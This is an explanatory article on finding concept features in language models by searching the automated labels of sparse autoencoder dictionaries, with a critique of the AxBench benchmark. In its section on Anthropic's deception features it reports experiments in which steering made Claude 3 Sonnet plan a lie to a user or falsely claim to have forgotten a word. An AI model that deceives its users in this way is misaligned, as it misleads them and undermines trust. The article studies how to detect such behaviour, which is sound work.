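# Choosing concept features by searching the labels of feature dictionaries

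## How features get their labels and how analysts search them

Label search is a method for finding where a language model represents a concept. It comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. An analyst types a word such as "deception" into a search box, and software compares it with labels, which are short written descriptions of the model's internal features. Before any search, a small network splits the model's activity into features, and a language model writes a label for each one. An error in either step carries through to the search results.

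A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it holds a long list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. A single number in that list rarely has a single meaning, since most neurons respond in several unrelated contexts. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activation vectors. They hypothesize that a concept corresponds to a direction, and that a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions because the directions can overlap a little.

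### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few active entries out of a large set. Each entry is a feature, and the full set for one layer is a feature dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model from the AI company Anthropic. In their version, feature $i$ has the activation

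$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, $\mathbf{w}_i$ the feature's encoder direction and $b_i$ an offset. ReLU turns negative values into zero. The network then rebuilds the vector as

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, $\mathbf{b}$ a constant vector and $F$ the number of features. Training minimises the squared distance between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ plus a penalty, $\lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert$, which keeps most features at zero on most tokens. The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals.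 Whatever sits in the remainder has no feature, and so no label for a search to match.

Detection uses the encoder direction and steering uses the decoder direction. The decoder direction is what the feature contributes to the activation vector. The encoder direction has to pick out that contribution while other, overlapping features are active, so it can point in a different direction from the decoder. In a toy case with two dimensions, two features have decoder directions $\mathbf{d}_1 = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{d}_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. If only feature 2 is present, at strength 1, the activation vector is (0.6, 0.8), and a detector built on $\mathbf{d}_1$ gives a reading of 0.6 even though feature 1 is absent. An encoder direction of (1, −0.75) gives 1 on $\mathbf{d}_1$ and exactly 0 on $\mathbf{d}_2$, but it would steer badly, because adding it to a vector adds about 1.56 units of feature 1 and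 removes about 0.94 units of feature 2.

### How a language model writes the labels

Nobody can read through 34 million features, so labelling is automated. The method goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which used GPT-4 to write and score explanations for every neuron in GPT-2. OpenAI called the explanations imperfect. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the procedure to SAE features, at an estimated cost of 200 dollars per million labels.

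To label features, Paulo and colleagues first ran 10 million tokens of web text through each model, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded where every feature was active. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, about 30% of the features fired no more than 200 times and 15% never fired. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. So the choice of text partly determines which features can get a usable label.

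For each feature, they then took 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it was active, marked the active tokens and listed their activation strengths. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, read the excerpts and wrote a short description of what they had in common, which became the feature's label.

The last step scores the label by how well it predicts the feature's activity. In simulation scoring, OpenAI's original method, a language model reads the label and a text and guesses how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the correlation between these guesses and the true activations. This takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues also tried easier tasks. In detection scoring, the scoring model reads whole excerpts and picks out those on which the feature should fire. This tests the label and is different from using a feature as a detector. In fuzzing, the scoring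 model reads excerpts with some tokens marked and identifies the excerpts in which the correct tokens are marked.

The scores partly agreed with human ratings. On 81 labels and 700 excerpts, the rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection scoring. It was only 0.32 for a score that compared embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). This low correlation is relevant to label search because the largest public site also uses embeddings to search labels, although it compares a query with a label.

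More recent work tries to improve on one-pass labels. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) say that natural-language labels can be vague and inconsistent, and replace them with a structured notation that is as accurate and more concise. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) use an agent to propose competing hypotheses about a feature and test each on prompts written for the purpose. They report that this gives sharper explanations than one-shot labels.

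### What a label leaves out

A label can only cover the examples given to the labelling model. Many pipelines use the strongest activations, and Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from these were concise and specific but less accurate on weaker activations. Sampling from the whole range helped, but made some labels too broad to mean much. The choice of examples matters because weaker activations often occur on different content. Templeton and colleagues report that the strongest activations of one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones were on similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions.

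EleutherAI, the research group behind the open-source labelling pipeline, illustrated the two errors in a July 2024 post. Suppose a feature fires on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Either label would seem reasonable to someone skimming search results.

Labels can also omit a feature's effect on the output, because a labelling model that reads only input text gets no information about how the feature changes the next token. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words connected with reputation, although the texts on which it fires have no simple pattern. Its ordinary label got a detection score of only 0.6. EleutherAI found a feature in Pythia, a small research model, that fired on function words and punctuation and raised the probability of "her", "she" and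 "herself". For such cases, Paulo and colleagues proposed intervention scoring, which measures how much easier it is to guess the label from text that the model wrote while the feature was altered. Across their sample, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so a feature may still have a clear effect when its label describes the inputs poorly.

Label scores also give little information about texts on which the feature does not fire. The scoring model uses the label to predict whether the feature fires on an excerpt. An analyst who wants a lie detector uses the feature to predict whether a text contains a lie, so the dangerous case is a lie on which the feature stays at zero. Scoring rarely includes such a case, because the excerpts on which the feature does not fire come from random text, and few random excerpts contain a lie. EleutherAI concedes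 that random counterexamples are a weak check. It also tried a harder test, in which a model wrote ten new texts to fit each label. For a significant fraction of the labels, none of the texts activated the feature, though some of these failures may be due to the model that wrote the texts. Templeton and colleagues also had trouble measuring whether their features fire reliably on text that fits the description, and left this to future work.

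### Searching for "deception" on Neuronpedia

Most public label search happens on Neuronpedia, an open-source platform created by the engineer Johnny Lin, where users can search more than 50 million features and other vectors. *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) describes three ways to search it, which select features by different criteria.

"Search Explanations" searches the labels themselves. It uses an OpenAI model to convert the query into an embedding of 256 numbers, then looks for labels with a similar meaning. A copy of the platform's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, gives the example that a search for "cat" also brings up "feline", "tabby" and "animal". A query for "deception" can therefore match labels about lying, trickery or dishonesty that never use the word. The search compares the query with the label text and does not run the model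 under study.

Several of Neuronpedia's feature labels for Gemma 2 9B relate to deception. For the chat version, one layer-9 feature is labelled "words and phrases related to deception and dishonesty", and another, from a larger dictionary for the same layer, is labelled "terms related to deception or trickery". The base version has a layer-9 feature whose label refers to definitions and descriptions of terms for falsehood, which is a topic rather than an act. One feature at layer 31 has two labels, each written by a different model. One is "instances of dishonesty or lying", and the other refers to the word "lying" or "lied" and related behaviour. These are different hypotheses, because a person who lies in a transcript seldom uses the word. A feature at layer 38 has a label about statements related to dishonesty and misleading information. An analyst cannot tell from the labels which layer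 or dictionary to prefer.

Suppose the analyst opens feature 12748 at layer 20 of the chat version. Neuronpedia shows labels from three language models, all about deception, lying and misrepresentation, so the labelling looks stable. The feature is active on 0.459% of tokens. The page also lists the output tokens that the decoder direction raises most. Strings from computer code, such as "InputTagHelper" and "AspNetCore", are at the top of the list, and "lied" and "concealing" are fifth and sixth. On this evidence, the label may well describe the inputs, but there is little reason to expect that adding the direction will make the model deceive anyone.

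By contrast, a feature in Gemma 3 27B is labeled "deception, lying, dishonesty" on Neuronpedia, and the tokens it raises most are words for deception and lying in English, Hindi, Chinese and Bengali. The feature comes from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts what a part of the network will compute instead of rebuilding one activation vector. Even so, a direction that raises the word "lying" could make a model talk about lies without making it lie.

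With "Search via Inference", the analyst enters a text, and the platform runs it through the model and returns the features that fire most strongly on it. An analyst looking for deception features can therefore enter an actual lie, without using the word "deception". However, the results depend closely on the wording. Neuronpedia's documentation gives the example of a sentence about the novel *Great Expectations*. When the user sorts by the tokens of the title, the first result is a feature that fires on "Great".

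"TopK Search by Token" lists the strongest features for each token. Users can hide the marker at the start of a text, whose activations can obscure all the others, and can set a density threshold to hide features that fire too often. Lin had to raise this threshold to find a general feature for words that begin with "z", because a broad concept is active in more texts than a narrow one. A search for a general deception feature may also need a higher threshold. This mode covers only one dictionary at a time.

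Neuronpedia lets users test a candidate feature on new text, whichever search produced it. *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* calls this a crucial part of validating a researcher's understanding of a feature because the strongest examples can mislead.

### How Anthropic found its deception features

*Scaling Monosemanticity* is an early and much-cited source of safety-related features. Its appendix has a group headed "Deception and social manipulation", with descriptions such as "People misleading others, or institutions misleading the public". Templeton and colleagues describe a procedure other than searching a list of labels for "deception", although the appendix could easily suggest such a search.

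The researchers mainly searched by giving the model a text that involved the concept and looking at which features fired most strongly on particular tokens. The top features were often about syntax or punctuation, so they moved on to sets of prompts, keeping the features that fired on every positive example and dropping those that also fired on negative ones. Claude models wrote some of the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good. The researchers also looked at features whose decoder directions were close to that of a feature they had already found, and ranked features by their estimated effect on a chosen output token. To find a feature about unsafe code, they fitted a linear classifier to a small dataset.

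Analysts used prompts to choose candidate features, then used labels to help read them. Templeton and colleagues say that automated labels made all of these methods much more effective, because a label works like a helpful variable name. Claude wrote most of the descriptions in the appendix, and people wrote the rest.

The deception experiments give some reason to doubt that a label search would have done as well. In one test, the researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, which is impossible for a model of this kind. One of the features active just before the reply was for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When the researchers fixed this feature at twice its maximum value, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. In another test, fixing a feature for secrecy or discreetness at five times its maximum led the model to plan a lie to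 the user. Neither feature's description contains the word "deception". A similarity search for that word might have returned "secrecy" some way down the list, but it would probably have been less likely to find "internal conflicts". Each result is a single demonstration, and nobody compared these features with the ones that have "deception" in their labels.

Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Their study does not show that any of its features is useful for safety.

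### Steering, and directions that need no dictionary

Steering changes a model's output by changing its activation vectors as it runs. The simplest form is addition, which moves every vector by the same amount along the decoder direction:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Clamping fixes the feature at a chosen value $c$. The researcher splits $\mathbf{x}$ into the SAE's reconstruction and an error term, sets $f_i$ to $c$ in the reconstruction, and puts the error term back unchanged. All other parts cancel, which leaves

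$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \left(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\right)\mathbf{d}_i$$

So clamping adds $\mathbf{d}_i$ in an amount that varies from token to token. On tokens where the feature was inactive, clamping to $c$ gives the same result as adding $c\,\mathbf{d}_i$. Clamping to zero removes the feature where it was active and changes nothing elsewhere.

Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every token, typically to values between −10 and 10 times a feature's observed maximum. Interesting effects usually required values outside the natural range, but values around 100 times the maximum made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. A steering result therefore depends on both the feature and the strength, so a failure at one strength is only weak evidence about the feature.

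Difference-in-means is the standard simple alternative. It requires a set $P$ of texts with the concept and a set $N$ without it, and no dictionary or label:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in P}\mathbf{x} \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in N}\mathbf{x}$$

Each $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector of one text, for example at its last token. One can detect the concept by using the product $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ as a score, and steer by adding a multiple of $\mathbf{v}$.

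Templeton and colleagues compared feature steering with difference-in-means steering on seven concepts. For two of them, difference-in-means worked about as well as the feature. For the other five, including secrecy and sycophancy, only the feature worked. But they had picked the seven concepts because feature steering had already succeeded on them, and they computed each difference from just one or two positive and negative examples. They say difference-in-means may do as well or better with more examples. AxBench, a later benchmark discussed next, claims in its subtitle that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders.

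### Measuring a feature as a detector

Suppose an analyst has picked a feature by its label and wants to know whether it detects lies. Recall is the share of lies on which the feature fires. Precision is the share of firings that are lies. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counted as half:

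$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

In an invented example, a feature labelled "lying" fires on 10 of 100 transcripts in which the speaker lies and on 2 of 100 honest ones. Its precision is 83% (10/12), but its recall is only 10% (10/100). If we ignore how strongly the feature fires, its AUROC is 0.54, because it fires on neither transcript in most pairs of a lying and an honest one, and those pairs count as ties.

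Half the transcripts in the test set were lies, which is not true of real traffic. Suppose 1% of real transcripts are lies. Then 10,000 transcripts include 100 lies, of which the feature catches 10, and 9,900 honest transcripts, of which it flags 198. The feature's recall is still 10%, but its precision falls to 10/208, or about 5%.

A labelling model could still have labelled the invented feature "lying" while correctly describing the examples it was given. This would happen if the ten lies happened to produce the ten strongest activations and the model was given only those. A sample of weaker activations would reveal the false alarms. The 90 missed lies are harder to notice because they make up less than 1% of the transcripts on which the feature does not activate, so a random sample of 100 of those transcripts would contain about one missed lie.

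### Three ways label search fails

A label search misses the best feature for detecting or steering a concept when that feature's label doesn't match the query. The internal-conflict feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is a plausible example. Example-based selection can find such a feature because it ignores labels and looks for the feature that best separates texts with the concept from texts without it. It cannot help when the dictionary has no suitable feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in the dictionary of 34 million features. They expect rare concepts to need larger dictionaries.

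A wrong label may be too broad or too narrow, or it may confuse a word with the behaviour the word names. The layer-31 feature with its two labels would be easy to check. An analyst could give the model lies that contain no word for lying and honest sentences that do contain one, then see which set makes the feature fire.

A missing effect is harder to spot because the label can accurately describe the texts on which the feature fires, even though steering with the feature does not produce the concept. The code strings at the top of feature 12748's output list suggest this problem but don't prove it, because the list covers only the direct effect on the next token, and later layers can do more with the change. Output scores, which measure how far steering raises the tokens associated with a feature, are one attempt to catch the problem before anyone relies on the feature.

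## AxBench's test of labelled features on 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that detect a concept inside a language model or steer the model towards it. Its concepts come from Neuronpedia's feature labels, so each concept is the label of one SAE feature. The benchmark compares that feature with prompting, fine-tuning and directions computed from example texts.

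Label search is easier in AxBench than in practice because the query is the label itself, so nothing has to be retrieved. The comparison can therefore reveal a wrong label or a missing effect, but not a failure to find the right feature. Real searches can also fail in that way, so an analyst who takes the top result will probably do worse than AxBench's figures.

### Concepts and texts

The features come from Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google released for its Gemma 2 models. Wu and colleagues used layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, both in their chat versions. In November 2024 they downloaded up to 16,000 labels per dictionary, most of them written by GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini, and sampled 500 for each of the four layers.

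The labels vary a lot in precision. "References to rental services and associated equipment" is narrow, and "Layout attributes in a UI design context" is at least clear, but "Statements about the nature and condition of entities" would fit almost any text.

Each concept has 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without, and roughly 72 test examples. Each example is an instruction with a response. To make the positive examples, GPT-4o mini first classified the concept as ordinary text, code or mathematics. It then answered instructions of that kind and worked the concept into each answer. It was prompted to avoid copying words from the label where possible, and to keep the answer related to the concept even if the result was not fully coherent. The training texts for one concept cost less than one US cent.

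The negative examples are the same for every concept. They are answers that the Gemma model under study gave without any instruction about a concept. The instructions it answered are 70% text, 15% code and 15% mathematics.

The test set also has hard negatives, which use a word connected with the concept in an unrelated sense. GPT-4o mini listed up to ten words related to the concept, looked for another meaning of each, and checked that this meaning did not overlap with the concept. It then wrote an answer that used the word in the other meaning. For example, the data include the concept "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts", for which a suitable hard negative would be an answer about plant roots. A detector that reacts to the word "root" alone would wrongly flag it. The number of hard negatives differs between concepts because GPT-4o mini had instructions to skip those that were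 too vague or too technical.

### The methods

For the method called SAE, Wu and colleagues used the feature with the matching label and steered by addition.

SAE-A uses the same dictionary but selects features by example instead of by label. It takes each feature's highest activation on every training text, computes the feature's AUROC over those texts, and keeps the feature with the highest AUROC. The difference between SAE and SAE-A shows how much performance is lost by choosing by label.

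Several other methods, including difference-in-means, compute a new direction from the training texts. A linear probe is a classifier trained to distinguish tokens in positive texts from tokens in negative ones. A supervised steering vector is a direction trained so that adding it to the activations makes the positive responses more likely.

Wu and colleagues also propose a method of their own, ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning), which trains one direction $\mathbf{w}$ for detection and steering together. The detection score of token $i$, with activation vector $\mathbf{h}_i$, is

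$$s_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{h}_i\cdot\mathbf{w})$$

During training, the method adds $\mathbf{w}$ to every token in proportion to the average of the $k$ highest scores in the text:

$$\mathbf{h}_i' = \mathbf{h}_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in\mathrm{TopK}} s_j\Big)\mathbf{w}$$

The training then adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ to make the positive response more probable under this change, with a penalty on all scores outside the top $k$. If $\mathbf{w}$ detects nothing in a positive text, the average is zero and the change has no effect, so $\mathbf{w}$ must both detect the concept and steer towards it to make the response more probable. Once trained, $\mathbf{w}$ detects and steers in the same way as a difference-in-means direction.

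The remaining methods need no direction. For detection by prompting, GPT-4o mini rates how strongly the concept is present in the text. For steering by prompting, a language model turns the concept into a paragraph of instructions, which goes before the user's request. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, trains small additions to the model's weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit to its activations. The simplest detector is a bag of words, which doesn't use Gemma's activations. It counts the words in a text and feeds the counts to a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier.

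### Scoring a steered response

To test steering, Wu and colleagues took ten instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a set of requests to a chat assistant, and generated up to 128 tokens for each. They tried every steering direction at 14 strengths. They used half of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and computed the final score on the other half.

GPT-4o mini judged each response three times, with a rating of 0, 1 or 2. The concept rating $c$ is for how well the response includes the concept, the instruction rating $r$ for how closely it relates to the request, and the fluency rating $f$ for how natural it reads. The overall score is the harmonic mean

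$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{r}+\frac{1}{f}}$$

and is 0 if any rating is 0.

In one example, the request was to explain natural selection, and the concept was "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". With prompting, Gemma 2 9B compared nature to an artist refining a sculpture, then gave a sound explanation using birds' beaks as an example. The ratings were 1, 2 and 2, so the score is 3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. With the SAE feature, the model described natural selection as if it were a successful public event with enthusiastic participants. The ratings were 1, 1 and 2, so the score is 3/(1 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.2. If the model had written cheerfully about something else, an instruction rating of 0 would have made the score 0.

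A response can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Since the lowest nonzero score is 1, the share of a method's responses that scored above zero can't be higher than its average score.

### Detection results

These are the averages over the four sites. The win rate is the share of concepts on which steering with a method beat steering with the label-matched SAE feature, with ties counted as half.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) | Steering win rate against SAE |
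|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| SAE-A (chosen by example) | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | – | – |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 | 34.3% |
| SAE (matched by label) | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 | 89.0% |
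| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 82.5% |

The label-matched feature scores far below the simple methods. Difference-in-means, the probe and ReFT-r1 score highest, with no statistically significant difference between them.

The average labelled feature's AUROC of 0.695 matches that of a detector that fires on 39% of positive texts and no negative ones. If such a detector fires on a share $q$ of the positives, those texts score above every negative and the rest tie with the negatives, so its AUROC is $q + (1-q)/2 = (1+q)/2$, which equals 0.695 when $q$ = 39%. The real features presumably fire on some negatives as well.

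SAE-A reaches 0.917 with the same dictionaries. The gap between the label-matched feature and difference-in-means is 0.247, and choosing by example recovers 0.222 of it, or about 90% (82% to 95% at individual sites). So on these texts the dictionaries contained good detectors, but the labels were attached to worse ones. SAE-A could select the labelled feature whenever it was best, so a gain this large means it often selected another. An analyst who relied on the label would have missed the better feature, even though the search had worked perfectly.

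Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 3,600 extra negative texts, so that only about 1% of the texts were positive, which is closer to real use. They scored this test with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The ranking hardly changed and the labelled features still did poorly, even though sparse features stay at zero on most texts, which could have helped them here.

Every method scores each token, and it is unclear how Wu and colleagues combine these scores into one for the whole text. They define the text's score as the highest token score, but describe it as the mean when they report the results. The choice could affect an SAE feature that fires strongly on a single word, because a mean over ninety tokens would dilute that activation.

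### Steering results

Prompting has the highest average score, 0.894, followed by the fine-tuning methods. ReFT-r1 is the best of the steering directions at 0.543, and difference-in-means gets 0.239. The label-matched SAE feature gets 0.165. By the upper limit above, at least 83% of its responses scored zero because they left out the concept, ignored the request or were not fluent. With prompting, between 45% and 89% of responses scored above zero.

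Prompting's lead was wider on the larger model. Prompting scored about 0.7 on Gemma 2 2B and over 1.07 on Gemma 2 9B, while the SAE features scored between 0.14 and 0.19 on both. ReFT-r1 came close to prompting at layer 10 of the 2B model, scoring 0.633 to prompting's 0.698, but it scored at most 0.630 on the 9B model.

The paper's text gives higher win rates than its table for difference-in-means (61.6% instead of 58.7%) and ReFT-r1 (88.0% instead of 81.8%). The table's averages agree with its own entries for the four sites, so they are safer to use. With either figure, difference-in-means beats the labelled feature on roughly three concepts in five, which is only a modest improvement.

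Training on labelled examples did not guarantee good steering. Wu and colleagues trained the linear probe and the supervised steering vector on texts written for the concept, but both scored below the SAE feature, at 0.098 and 0.026 respectively. Two methods based on principal components, which find the direction of greatest variation in the activations or in their differences, also scored lower than the SAE feature.

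Choosing features by example closed most of the gap in detection but did not improve steering. SAE-A averaged 0.157 on steering, against 0.165 for the label-matched feature, and was slightly worse at three of the four sites. Wu and colleagues conclude that "better classification does not directly lead to better steering".

The likely reason is that SAE-A selects a feature by when it fires, without any information about how the feature's decoder direction affects the output. The linear probe has the same weakness, since it can classify using any difference between the two sets of texts, including a by-product of the concept that has no influence on what the model writes next. The three best detectors differ by only 0.004 in AUROC, but their steering scores are 0.239, 0.098 and 0.543. The highest score is for ReFT-r1, the only one of the three whose training takes the model's output into account.

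A good result on example texts is therefore evidence only that the feature detects the concept. Anyone who wants to steer with the feature has to test steering separately.

### Making a direction from the label

A label can also be used to create a new direction. In AxBench, a language model writes texts that fit the label, and difference-in-means or ReFT-r1 computes a direction from them. This costs less than a cent per concept, so it is a realistic alternative to searching for an existing feature. Fewer texts may also be enough. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 on between 6 and 144 examples for ten concepts and found that its scores levelled off as the number of examples grew.

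AxBench then built directions from about 16,000 labels for each of the two models. Neuronpedia hosts the ReFT-r1 dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and users can search its labels as they would an SAE's. AxBench started with each label and fitted a direction to it, which removes the risk that a labelling model guessed wrongly about an existing feature. The remaining risk is that the written texts represent the concept poorly.

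Wu and colleagues also trained a version of Gemma 2 2B to generate a ReFT-r1 direction from a description alone. They tested it on the 500 concepts, which they had kept out of its training data. At layer 20, its directions had AUROCs of 0.945 on the 2B model and 0.965 on the 9B model, almost the same as those of directions trained on examples. Steering scores fell more, from 0.509 to 0.415 on the 2B model and from 0.630 to 0.466 on the 9B model, but were still more than twice those of the labelled SAE features at the same sites. The concepts may not have been entirely new to the generator, since the label lists contain many near-duplicates, including a group of at least five labels about error messages in the 2B list.

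### Objections to the detection test

Wu and colleagues concede that Neuronpedia's labels lean towards single tokens and miss more abstract ideas, and that the poor SAE results are at least partly due to the labelling. This is a good defence of SAEs, but it doesn't help label search, which has only the labels to go on. Better labels might well raise the score. But concepts close to a single word should be the easy case, because it is simple to check whether a feature fires on that word. Deception has no characteristic word, so there is little reason to expect the average labelled feature to do better on it.

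GPT-4o mini had to avoid the label's words where it could when writing the texts, which may have made the easy case harder. For example, if a feature fires on the word "said" and its label describes the act of saying something, a positive text might use "explained" or "remarked" instead, and the feature would not fire. The label would be too broad, but the test would exaggerate how often that error matters in natural text.

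A related objection is that all the positive texts come from the labels. If a label is wrong, the texts illustrate the wrong concept, and the feature fails even if it detects its actual concept well. EleutherAI had already found that texts written to fit a label often fail to activate the feature. The test is right for label search, because the analyst also starts from the label's wording, but it is unfair as a measure of the dictionary, for which SAE-A's 0.917 is the better guide.

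The negative texts are a more serious problem. All concepts share them, so some must happen to contain the concept being tested, especially when it is as vague as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities". When a feature correctly fires on such a text, the test counts a false alarm. A trained method is affected less, because it can learn whatever else separates the positive texts from the negative ones.

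A detector could also score well by recognising the writer or the genre instead of the concept. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive texts, while Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives. For a code concept, all the positives are answers to coding instructions, while 85% of the negative instructions are not about code. GPT-4o mini also wrote the hard negatives, which limits how much a detector can gain by recognising the writer, but they are only part of the test set.

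The bag of words has no access to the model's activations but still scores 0.914, ahead of SAE-A at two of the four sites. Wu and colleagues say that it exploits statistical biases in machine-written text. Difference-in-means scores 0.942, only 0.028 higher, so its score is weak evidence that it detects the concept from the activations rather than vocabulary and style. Some of the features SAE-A chose may also respond to vocabulary and style, which would help to explain why they steer so poorly.

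Counting words is enough to score 0.914, so the task is not hard, and the label-matched feature, at 0.695, fails to detect something visible in the words themselves. Because the task is this easy, the 90% figure may overstate how much example-based selection would recover on more natural texts.

No SAEs were available for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, so Wu and colleagues used SAEs trained on the base version. Features can shift when a base model is trained as an assistant, but this mismatch can hardly be the main cause of the poor results, because the labelled features did no better on the 9B model, whose labels came from a dictionary for the chat version. Their detection scores were lower there, 0.631 and 0.659 against 0.735 and 0.755, and steering was about the same. The comparison isn't clean, because the label list for the 9B model came from a much larger dictionary, with 131,000 features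 instead of 16,000. Larger dictionaries tend to have narrower features, which would miss more of the positive texts.

### Objections to the steering test

Anthropic's researchers steered by clamping features, while AxBench adds the decoder direction. Wu and colleagues also tried clamping, which averaged 0.088, against 0.165 for adding the direction. The large gap is surprising, because the two operations should be identical on tokens where the feature is inactive. Wu and colleagues also noticed that small clamping values had much the same effect as large ones, which they call odd. The formula in their appendix leaves out the step that sets inactive features to zero. If their code also omits this step, clamping would have changed the activations by a different amount on every token, and the result would be weak evidence about clamping as Anthropic uses it.

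Some of the low scores for other methods depend on the set-up. Wu and colleagues chose the training settings for all their trained directions by detection AUROC, which their own evidence suggests is a poor guide to steering. Their supervised steering vector scored 0.001 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the same method on the same model and layer with new training texts. In their test, the method raised the overall score by at least 0.1 and the concept rating by 0.706, more than twice as much as difference-in-means did. So AxBench's finding that several supervised methods steer worse than an SAE feature may not hold under other settings.

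The labelled SAE features did not benefit in the same way. Yang and colleagues used AxBench's 500 concepts, but had DeepSeek-V3.2 write pairs of responses to the same instruction, only one of which expresses the concept. This removes the clues from genre and writer that AxBench's training texts contain. In a test on 50 of the concepts at layer 20 of the 2B model, difference-in-means still passed the threshold of a 0.1 gain in overall score. Neither SAE nor SAE-A is among the methods that passed. Yang and colleagues measured only steering, so their results don't show whether AxBench's detection ranking would stay the same with this correction.

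The judge is another possible source of error. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive texts and judged the responses, and Wu and colleagues also used it for all their steering prompts. It may therefore favour text that presents a concept the way it would, which would help prompting more than an SAE feature. In one example in the appendix, the model wrote about sunshine, picnics and laughter and ignored the question about natural selection, yet the response is rated 0 for the concept and 2 for the instruction, the reverse of what one would expect. This may just be a copying mistake, since the previous example has the same three ratings.

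Choosing the strength also adds noise. Wu and colleagues picked the best of 14 strengths using five responses at each. When a method succeeds on fewer than one response in six, a strength can easily win by chance, and a poor choice then lowers the score on the other five instructions. Prompting avoids this problem because it has no strength to choose. This noise could account for part of the SAE's low score, but hardly for the difference between 0.165 and 0.894.

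*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) argues that AxBench assumes a fixed set of concepts shared by all methods, while methods such as SAEs find their own features, which may not match any concept chosen in advance. But AxBench's concepts are the SAE features' own labels, which should have favoured the SAE, so the objection holds only if those labels are inaccurate. An analyst who searches for "refusal" also starts with a fixed concept, whatever features the dictionary contains.

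AxBench also does not measure most side effects. It checks that a response is fluent and related to the request, but steering might also make a model worse at mathematics or easier to talk into harmful answers. Yang and colleagues measured eleven side effects, including changes in general knowledge, reasoning, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Several steering methods published after AxBench score higher than prompting on AxBench's measure. In the broader test, any of these that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had worse side effects. Methods that take a direction straight from activations or from an existing dictionary, such as difference-in-means and SAE steering, generally had a worse trade-off between expressing the concept and avoiding side effects than methods trained for steering.

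On Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, which also ranks steering methods, one of these newer methods, HyperSteer, scores 0.917 and prompting scores 0.894. HyperSteer is a network that generates a steering vector from a description of the concept. Its average covers only the two layer-20 sites, where prompting averages 0.903, so its lead on the same sites is 0.014 rather than 0.023.

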